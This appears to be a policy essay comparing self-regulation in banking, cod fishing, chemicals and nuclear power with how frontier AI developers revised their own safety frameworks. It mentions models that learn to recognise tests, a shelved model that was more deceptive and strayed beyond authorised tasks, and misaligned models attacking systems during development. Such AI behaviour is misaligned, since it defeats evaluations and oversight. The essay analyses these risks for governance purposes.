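A large bank that takes too much risk can wipe out its shareholders, and its lenders may lose money too. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, had relied on both groups to keep banks careful. He had believed that banks acting in their own interest would do what was necessary to protect their shareholders. *Greenspan Concedes Error on Regulation* (Andrews, 2008) reports that on 23 October 2008, during the worst financial crisis in 70 years, he told a congressional committee that he was "in a state of shocked disbelief". He called his earlier belief a "mistake" and "a flaw in the model", according to the Washington Examiner's *Greenspan denies blame for crisis, admits ‘flaw’*.

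External costs can't fully explain the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks ruined themselves as well as imposing enormous losses on other people. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two of the largest American investment banks, both disappeared as independent companies that year.

One explanation is that the people who took the risks had already collected their pay. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated in *The Wages of Failure* (2010) that between 2000 and 2008 the top executives took about $1.4 billion out of Bear Stearns and $1 billion out of Lehman in bonuses and share sales. They lost heavily on the shares they still held, but nobody made them return the money they had taken out.

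Other evidence suggests that many bankers misjudged the danger. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found in 2011 that banks did no better in the crisis, and possibly did worse, when their chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders. Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong found that managers who packaged mortgages for sale to investors generally hadn't sold their own homes before prices fell, so they seem to have believed in the boom themselves.

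A banker who saw the danger still had to compete. Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, told the Financial Times in July 2007 that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". A bank that gave up risky mortgages in 2005 would have reported lower profits than its rivals for about two years before anyone could see that it was right.

Lenders might have restrained the banks, but many of them expected a government rescue and so had little reason to ask what the banks did with their money. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two private companies with government backing, bought mortgages and guaranteed them for investors. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, cite a congressional study that put the value of this backing to Fannie Mae at $2 billion in excess profits. When the government took over both companies in 2008, lenders got their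 money back but shareholders lost nearly everything. The expectation of rescue therefore probably did more to weaken lenders' scrutiny than to reassure shareholders. Even lenders could not count on a rescue, and Lehman's did not get one.

Supervisors were supposed to catch what lenders missed, and Taylor and Wolak blame them less for lacking rules than for failing to enforce the ones they had. Fannie Mae found jobs for politicians' friends and relatives and paid well-known economists for studies that played down the risk to taxpayers. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the biggest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed", according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied how other industries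 had handled catastrophic risks.

Like the banks, AI developers compete on short-term results, assess many of their own risks, and may become too important for a government to let them fail. The prospect of a bailout limits what a company can lose, a problem that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* calls "charity hazard". Money can repair much of the damage from a banking crisis, and a developer could expect a rescue after an expensive accident, but hardly after a permanent loss of control over AI. A bigger worry is that nobody has data on AI catastrophes comparable to the decades of data bankers had on house prices and defaults, and bankers still got the risk badly wrong.

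### The Newfoundland cod fishery

People fished for cod off Newfoundland and Labrador for almost five centuries, and whole towns depended on it. Until the 1950s they rarely took more than about 300,000 tonnes a year from the main stock, northern cod. Then factory trawlers arrived from Europe and the Soviet Union. The catch peaked at about 810,000 tonnes in 1968 and fell to roughly 140,000 tonnes ten years later, because far fewer fish were left.

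Competition explains most of what happened up to this point. When one crew left fish to breed, another country's trawlers could catch them, so a crew that held back alone saved very few fish.

In 1977 Canada took control of the waters up to 200 miles from its coast, which covered most of the stock. It limited the total catch, and in the early 1980s it gave each company with large trawlers its own share, so that none had to race the others for fish. Foreign boats still fished just beyond the 200-mile limit, and Canadian fishers still argued about their shares, but unrestricted competition for the fish had ended. The government planned to take only about a fifth of the fishable stock each year, which should have allowed it to recover.

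The plan depended on knowing how many fish there were. Government scientists estimated this partly from research surveys and partly from how much cod the trawlers caught per hour. But catch rates reflected the crews' skill at finding cod more than the number of cod. They stayed high while the stock shrank, because cod gather in dense groups and crews with better equipment kept finding the groups that were left.

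If scientists estimate a fish stock at 1.3 million tonnes, a government quota of 260,000 tonnes is meant to take a fifth of it. If the stock is really only 650,000 tonnes, the same quota takes two-fifths. Something like this happened in the 1980s, when the yearly catch rose to about 270,000 tonnes. Inshore fishers, who worked from small boats near the coast, complained, correctly, that their catches were getting worse.

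By 1989 the scientists had realised they had greatly overestimated the stock, and their usual rule now implied a quota of about 125,000 tonnes. The government set it at 235,000, since a deeper cut would have closed fish plants in towns with no other employer. An independent panel under Leslie Harris reported in 1990 that the scientists had been falsely reassured by misleading data and too confident in their forecasts. The panel also recommended a smaller cut than the scientists' rule required.

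On 2 July 1992 Canada's fisheries minister, John Crosbie, closed the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador. About 30,000 people lost their work, and the spawning stock was down to a few per cent of its size in the early 1960s. The closure was supposed to last two years, but Canada did not reopen the commercial fishery until 2024, with a quota of 18,000 tonnes. Biologists still disagree about how much unusually cold water contributed to the collapse, but Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that overfishing was enough to explain it.

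The second half of this history is more worrying for AI because it suggests that even a binding limit on every competitor can fail if it rests on a poor measure of the danger. A developer that counts how often its models misbehave in tests might see the number fall because the models have become safer, or because they have learned to recognise tests. The 1989 decision is also a warning about timing, because by the time the evidence was good enough to persuade the scientists, acting on it had become very expensive. AI developers may have even less time to react, since the cod declined over decades and AI capabilities can change within months.

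### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The company later settled the main claims for $470 million, a small sum for so many deaths. But the accident also damaged other chemical companies, because most people didn't distinguish between them. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

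The industry responded with Responsible Care, a voluntary programme that began in Canada in 1985. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, adopted it in October 1989 and required every member to take part. Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. They chose their own targets and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the rules, but by the late 1990s it had never done so.

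King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether self-regulation worked. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions data that American factories must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production, and measured how fast companies improved from year to year.

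Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, improved no faster than non-members. They improved significantly more slowly in one type of statistical model, while another, which allows for lasting differences between companies, showed no significant difference. The second model's estimate depends only on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it can't rule out a modest effect. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years studied, and improvement sped up after 1990 among non-members but not among members. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to be members, and King and Lenox suspect that some used the programme to hide poor performance.

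In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticise the data King and Lenox used to adjust for changes in output, because plants reported those changes inconsistently. A plant whose production fell by 20% might report this as 0.8, 8 or 80. They also note that companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so members may have differed from non-members from the start. Their published study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), tries to correct for this self-selection and reaches a harsher conclusion, that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. That is about as much as the average plant cut in four years.

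The same two economists found nearly the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. A different method puts the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15% on the same baseline, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Outside inspection doesn't seem to have added much, since *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant further reduction after the programme made independent certification mandatory in 2005.

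If both results are right, this is probably because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while neighbours made ill by routine pollution may never trace their illnesses to it. Self-interest would then have protected people from the harms that also hurt the companies.

The industry could also protect its reputation more cheaply than by cleaning up. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major crisis in the industry, and less once the industry had set up its programme. This benefited the companies but also made each less dependent on how the others behaved. King and Lenox note that a trade association can improve its members' image without reducing pollution, whereas a fishing community can't save its fish that way.

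Frontier developers who set their own risk thresholds are in a similar position to the members of Responsible Care. One advantage is that there are few of them, so a careless one is easier to notice and embarrass. But economists could check the chemical companies' claims only because the law required every large factory to report its emissions, and nobody has nearly as complete a record of AI developers' conduct.

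### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but it frightened the public so much that the American nuclear industry stopped expanding for more than three decades. Utilities had invested billions of dollars in their reactors, which the country could replace with coal or gas plants. A second accident at the worst-run plant in the country could have closed even the best-run one. The head of one utility told his peers, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Rees took the title of *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard account of what the industry did next, from this remark.

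Taylor and Wolak see this as the main contrast with banking. Public anger after a financial crisis stops short of shutting down all the banks because the economy needs them. Nuclear operators knew that the economy could do without their reactors.

In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police themselves. The oil spill commission described how it worked in 2011, when it covered 104 reactors:

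1. **Inspection.** A team of about 20 people examines each site every two years. Some are permanent inspectors and the rest come on loan from other utilities. They spend two weeks at the plant, where they watch crews handle simulated emergencies, and several more weeks on preparation and review.
2. **Grading.** Each site gets a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president shows the grades to all the utilities' chief executives in a private room. Anyone with a 4 has to explain it on the spot. A 5 leads to a shutdown.
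3. **Help.** Other utilities lend experts to a plant that is doing badly, and INPO checks whether it improves.
4. **Escalation.** If a plant has serious problems, INPO informs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close it.

One chief executive called the grading of nuclear plants by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) "management by embarrassment". INPO at first sent its reports to the whole industry, and its inspectors wrote them in such guarded language that they were of little use. The grading worked only after INPO began sending each report to the plant's owner alone, which made the inspectors more candid. Outsiders might dislike this change because the public has to trust that INPO and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission will act on what they know.

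From 1984 on, inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, reported pervasive safety problems at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where operators slept on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, resisted for years, even as INPO sent more inspectors and wrote increasingly stern letters. The plant stopped only when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered it to shut down. When the company proposed a plan for restarting it, a panel of industry experts assembled by INPO condemned the plan. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

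Insurance added steadier pressure. The operators' mutual insurer, which covers damage at the plants, charges less for sites with good INPO grades. An operator that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from elsewhere, and would risk losing its cover. None had tried this by the time the commission reported. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all operators also have to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's private insurance covers. But the law also caps their total liability, so they wouldn't bear the full cost of a very large accident.

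Nuclear operators also had little to gain from taking risks. Most were local monopolies whose prices the government set, so they couldn't win customers from other plants by skimping on safety. Taylor and Wolak warn that this has changed where reactors sell into open electricity markets. By their figures, running a reactor costs about $15 per megawatt-hour, while the price in Texas reached $3,000 at times in 2011. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would earn almost $3 million an hour after running costs, so its operator would be strongly tempted to postpone a safety shutdown.

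The safety record of American nuclear plants since 1979 is good. Unplanned shutdowns became rarer, especially at the plants that had been most prone to them, and workers' exposure to radiation fell sharply. Reactors also became more productive, going from less than half of their potential output in the early 1970s to about 91% in 2010. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) deserves only part of the credit, because over the same period the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules, larger companies took over many plants, and new pricing schemes rewarded reliability. Safety also partly paid for itself, since emergency shutdowns are expensive.

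The system also didn't catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had let the owner postpone the inspection that found the hole, and the agency's inspector general concluded that it had done so largely to save the company money.

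Comparing the Tennessee Valley Authority's nuclear and coal operations gives some idea of how much the outside pressure mattered. The company runs several nuclear plants under INPO's supervision. It also burned coal, and utilities had persuaded the government to rely on a voluntary plan for the toxic ash. In December 2008 a dam at one of its coal plants gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water. The company had good reasons to avoid both nuclear and ash accidents, but nobody graded its ash dams in front of its peers or could easily close them.

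INPO may now have trouble recruiting newcomers to the industry. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, but only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors has joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Some of the others say it is too early to decide. A start-up without a working reactor has much less to lose from an accident elsewhere than a utility that owns ten. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and its chairman justifies this partly by the industry's strong safety culture, which developed under a powerful regulator.

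### What nuclear power had that the others lacked

| Condition | Banks | Cod | Chemicals | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's failure clearly threatens the rest | Yes, but many expected a rescue | Yes, but too gradually | For accidents, much less for pollution | Yes |
| Someone competent measures the danger at each company | Poorly | Poorly | Members graded themselves | Yes |
| Cutting corners brings little profit | No | No | No | Yes, where the government set prices |
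| Someone can stop a company that refuses, and does | Rarely | Too late | No | Yes |

All four conditions were more favourable in nuclear power than in the other industries, so these cases can't show which condition mattered most. King and Lenox emphasise the power to punish, and the history of Peach Bottom supports their view. Authorities had that power over the banks and the cod fishery too, but they didn't understand the danger in time or didn't want to accept the consequences of acting on it.

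Three Mile Island was a lucky accident, since it terrified the nuclear industry without killing many people. The Hugging Face break-in may have a similar effect on AI developers. But nuclear operators were careful because they feared the public would give up nuclear power altogether. That threat becomes less credible for AI as more businesses depend on it, which makes the AI industry more like banking.

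Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, still think that AI companies' joint safety bodies can learn from nuclear power and aviation. But these bodies would face obstacles that the nuclear industry's INPO mostly avoided. The oil spill commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling and worried that companies would refuse to show inspectors their trade secrets, and that cooperating might violate competition law. Both problems are at least as serious for frontier developers. Utilities could lend one another inspectors because they weren't competing for the same customers. An OpenAI engineer on loan to Anthropic would learn what a direct competitor most wants to keep secret.

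An insurer might be able to inspect developers without competing with them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* proposes that governments require the leading developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, ideally through one specialised insurer they jointly own. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea, but the nuclear insurers are a reasonable precedent. Such an insurer would have good reason to charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it, but much less reason to worry about a catastrophe so large that it would bankrupt the insurer or leave nobody to make a claim.

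## What developers did when their own safety limits became costly

Frontier developers have also set limits for themselves, mostly in safety frameworks. These are published policies that set out which capabilities or risks call for particular safeguards or a halt. Each developer chose its own wording, so these limits test the shared-interest argument more directly than the history of banks or nuclear plants does. If a developer's interest in avoiding catastrophe is enough to make it keep a red line, it should keep the lines it drew itself when they start to delay its work or cost it money.

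### How to tell a correction from a retreat

A developer that keeps a limit when doing so is easy provides very little evidence for the shared-interest argument. Better evidence comes from cases where a model gets close to a threshold before the safeguards are ready, or a rival is about to pull ahead. The argument gains support if the developer then pays for the safeguards or accepts a delay, and loses support if it weakens the limit.

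Some changes are corrections, though. The early frameworks described abilities that no model had yet, so some thresholds were probably in the wrong place. A justified correction should rest on new evidence about the danger and make sense even if the developer had no rivals. It is easier to trust if it comes well before the limit would have required the developer to act, and if another safeguard still covers the same danger. Some corrections should make limits stricter, because developers can also underestimate dangers.

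A developer may abandon a safety limit without being cynical. In an assurance game, a developer that expects its rivals to race does best by racing too, even if it would much rather hold back. But it would still be abandoning its limit, which shouldn't happen if the shared-interest argument is right.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* dates from 21 May 2024. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, besides setting thresholds for "intolerable" risks, the signatories from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy models that exceed those thresholds. The promise made no exception for a company whose rivals were less careful, and it carried no penalty for breaking it.

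There was already reason for doubt. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four major developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

Publishing a framework takes little effort, but by Williams and Freund's count, at least eight of the 20 signatories had not published one by early 2026. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

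It is hard to prove that a company has exceeded a threshold that it wrote and can rewrite, so revisions to the companies' safety frameworks are better evidence of how developers treat their own limits than the Seoul text is.

### Small changes to Anthropic's policy

Anthropic revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, and it keeps a public log of the changes. These are the main ones apart from the rewrite of February 2026:

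| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model's ability to replicate on its own leads to more tests, but no longer automatically to stricter safeguards | At the level Anthropic first had in mind, the ability didn't warrant them |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Six months between full evaluations instead of three | Teams were putting frequent tests ahead of better ones |
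| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Unnecessary complexity |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The security standard for more capable models no longer covers sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state | Theft by insiders contributes little to the dangers in question |
| 3.3, May 2026 | A new threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons | It tracks the threat better |
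| 3.4, July 2026 | The threshold for automated AI research doesn't count as met if AI progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools make it much faster than it would otherwise be | The threshold is for the start of dramatic self-improvement |

The change on replication matters most for red lines, because nearly every list of them includes unauthorised self-replication. Anthropic gave a reason for the change that seems plausible and has nothing to do with competitors. But Anthropic had at first treated the ability as a trigger for stricter safeguards, and the table of thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no entry for it, although models had become far more capable in the meantime.

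The change on insiders has the most awkward timing. It took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first applied the standard to a model. Anthropic argued that a model that helps with weapons is dangerous mainly if many people can use it without safeguards, and that this is more likely to happen because someone gets around the filters than because someone steals the model. Few employees could steal a model anyway. This argument is about the danger, so it passes the most important test of a correction, but Anthropic made it just as the stricter wording was about to apply.

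Not every change loosened the policy. In Version 3.0, the novel-weapons threshold covered models that could significantly help a team cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers catastrophes comparable to COVID-19, but only if the model can replace a world-leading specialist, not just help. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

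The safeguards that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 are good evidence on the other side. Anthropic couldn't tell from its tests whether the model had crossed the threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons. It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution and has kept them through every later version of the policy.

### The promise to pause

When Anthropic announced its first Responsible Scaling Policy, it said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

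Version 3.0 (24 February 2026) dropped this language. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves, once required for future models, is now one of the recommendations.

Williams and Freund point out that the old promise always had exceptions. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example to stop a reckless developer from causing an imminent catastrophe. The second version broadened this considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

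People still disagree about what Anthropic had led them to expect. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, admits in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this impression. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the post recalls that employees never described the commitment as depending on other companies. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

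Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models came out before such studies could finish.
- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that governments would act once models reached dangerous thresholds. Instead, they gave priority to competitiveness and growth.
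- **Requirements that one company can't meet.** The think tank RAND had described a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and judged it "currently not possible".

Ambiguous test results are new evidence, but they're a better reason to redesign the tests than to drop the promise. Firstpost reports that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, two reasons that concern what competitors and governments do.

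The old policy was close to binding when Anthropic replaced it. One threshold would be crossed by a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but said that ruling out this level of capability was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced this threshold with a much higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one.

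The timing may look worse than it was, because Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year. Crossing the lower threshold would also have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a misaligned model, and it had just published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6 without waiting for a definite answer. Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguards already in place.

Dropping the promise to pause was still a retreat by the tests for a correction, because the decision depended on what competitors were doing and nothing equally strong replaced the promise. Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the rewrite fairly favourably. They thought Anthropic probably would not have paused anyway, and that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

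### A change in what happens by default

Besides the promise to delay while Anthropic has a significant lead, Version 3.0 contains other promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with similarly powerful models can show they have contained the catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match their overall level of protection and delay its own models until it can.

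This is how a player in an assurance game should behave, but the default has changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if it found a competitor was careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if it finds its competitors are careful or that it is well ahead.

The difference between the old and new policies would be small if developers knew a lot about one another's safeguards, but Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. The old policy required it to hold back then, while the new one allows it to continue. If several developers adopt the new rule and can't see what the others are doing, they could all continue, even if each would have held back with better information.

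### The threshold that Anthropic met in November

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the new policy's threshold for automated AI research. It can meet the threshold either by building models that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or by seeing or expecting AI progress to double in speed, largely because of AI. Because progress compounds, doubling its speed more than doubles the improvement in a year. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, they would improve 81-fold at twice the speed.

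Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the announcement in an amended share prospectus of 10 November. Anthropic based it on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on current models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerned only that model, while the announcement concerned a trend.

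In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than double. METR, which saw the unredacted figures, calculated a factor of 1.97, just under double. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Some of the forecasts behind the November decision remain secret, so outsiders can't check that decision.

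This supports Williams and Freund's argument that the old policy discouraged honesty about thresholds. Anthropic admitted that it had met a threshold in a doubtful case, shortly before selling shares to the public. But the admission had much milder consequences than it would have had a year earlier. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to pause if a model could double the speed of AI progress and the company lacked security able to stop theft by states. Under the current policy, meeting the threshold commits the company to security research, better records of its internal AI work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and externally reviewed reports, but none of these requires it to pause.

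Anthropic treats many of these measures as public goals rather than firm commitments, but it has met some of them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding ways around the company's filters on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic completed the system in October, almost three months early. This suggests that a company can take a non-binding goal seriously, at least when doing so doesn't delay a model.

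### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, committed the company to grading models by how dangerous they remained after it added safeguards. OpenAI would release only models with "a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below" and would stop developing any that scored above "high".

In the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain stronger than the other developer's.

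Under these conditions, a developer can't weaken its safeguards secretly, but it can do so gradually. Suppose one developer spends 100 units of effort on safeguards and a rival releases a similar model with 60. The first developer could drop to 61 and still be more careful than its rival. If a third company then releases its model with 40, the first could drop to 41. Each step might add little to the overall risk, because the rival's model is already available. If other developers adopted the same rule, the least careful one would in effect set the standard for all of them, much as the lowest number did in the coordination experiments.

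In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and said it would handle it through other rules, such as restrictions on political campaigning. That September, Google DeepMind instead added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Companies with much the same interest in avoiding catastrophe evidently disagree about which risks to track.

### Google's framework and its weapons pledge

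Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. In it, the company said that if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would pause development or deployment, or take other steps to keep the model from becoming dangerous without protection. In the version of 4 February 2025, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too. It reasonably argued that protecting one company's models from theft does society little good if thieves can steal an equally dangerous model elsewhere.

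All three of these leading developers now have policies that make part of their restraint depend on what their rivals do. None treats its fear of catastrophe as reason enough to keep every safeguard regardless. Their policies fit the assurance game much better than the claim that red lines are redundant.

On the same day in February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build weapons. It had made the pledge in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. The pledge ruled out weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google's new principles list no forbidden uses. They commit the company to "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

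Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the new principles by pointing to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", in which they thought democracies should lead. They did not argue that AI weapons were less harmful than Google had thought. This is the clearest retreat, but it is weak evidence of how developers treat dangers to themselves, because supplying weapons doesn't threaten Google's survival. Anthropic had a similar commercial interest but kept its own limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in 2026, and the Pentagon punished it for this.

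### Models that developers held back

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also accepted delays that cost them something.

Citing a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations in April, to help them secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

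Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales, though nothing in its policy seems to have required this. According to Williams and Freund, hacking had never been a formal category in the policy, and version 3.0 removed the references to hacking. Anthropic's choice to wait is evidence for the shared-interest argument. A lead of several months over the trend also made waiting less risky than it would have been in a close race.

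OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in was more expensive. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the models it meant to release and for longer on its largest run. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and the new security rules caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

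OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains why delaying the release wasn't enough. A model that is good at hacking and badly aligned can attack other systems during its own development, even if nobody asks it to.

The pause also tested the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development of any model with "critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its upcoming Astra models might have reached this level in hacking. It kept a significant number of projects paused until they met new security rules, but allowed others to continue under those rules. The limit therefore slowed OpenAI down but did not stop development completely, and OpenAI itself decided which safeguards were good enough.

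*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. OpenAI paused even though its closest rival had publicly declined to slow down, which a company in a simple prisoner's dilemma would not do. But OpenAI was also recovering from a public failure, and ignoring that failure could have hurt it more than the delay did.

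OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a new rule that a model must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. An untrustworthy agent is also a poor product, so shelving the model probably served both OpenAI's commercial interest and the public's safety. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

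That month Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

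Anthropic will also experiment with a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

### How much the delays were worth

Two of Anthropic's critics think these measures are far too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. In the model, if Anthropic kept to the 14-day waiting period throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about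 four weeks. These numbers are very uncertain, and Lifland favours a pause.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver going 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85.

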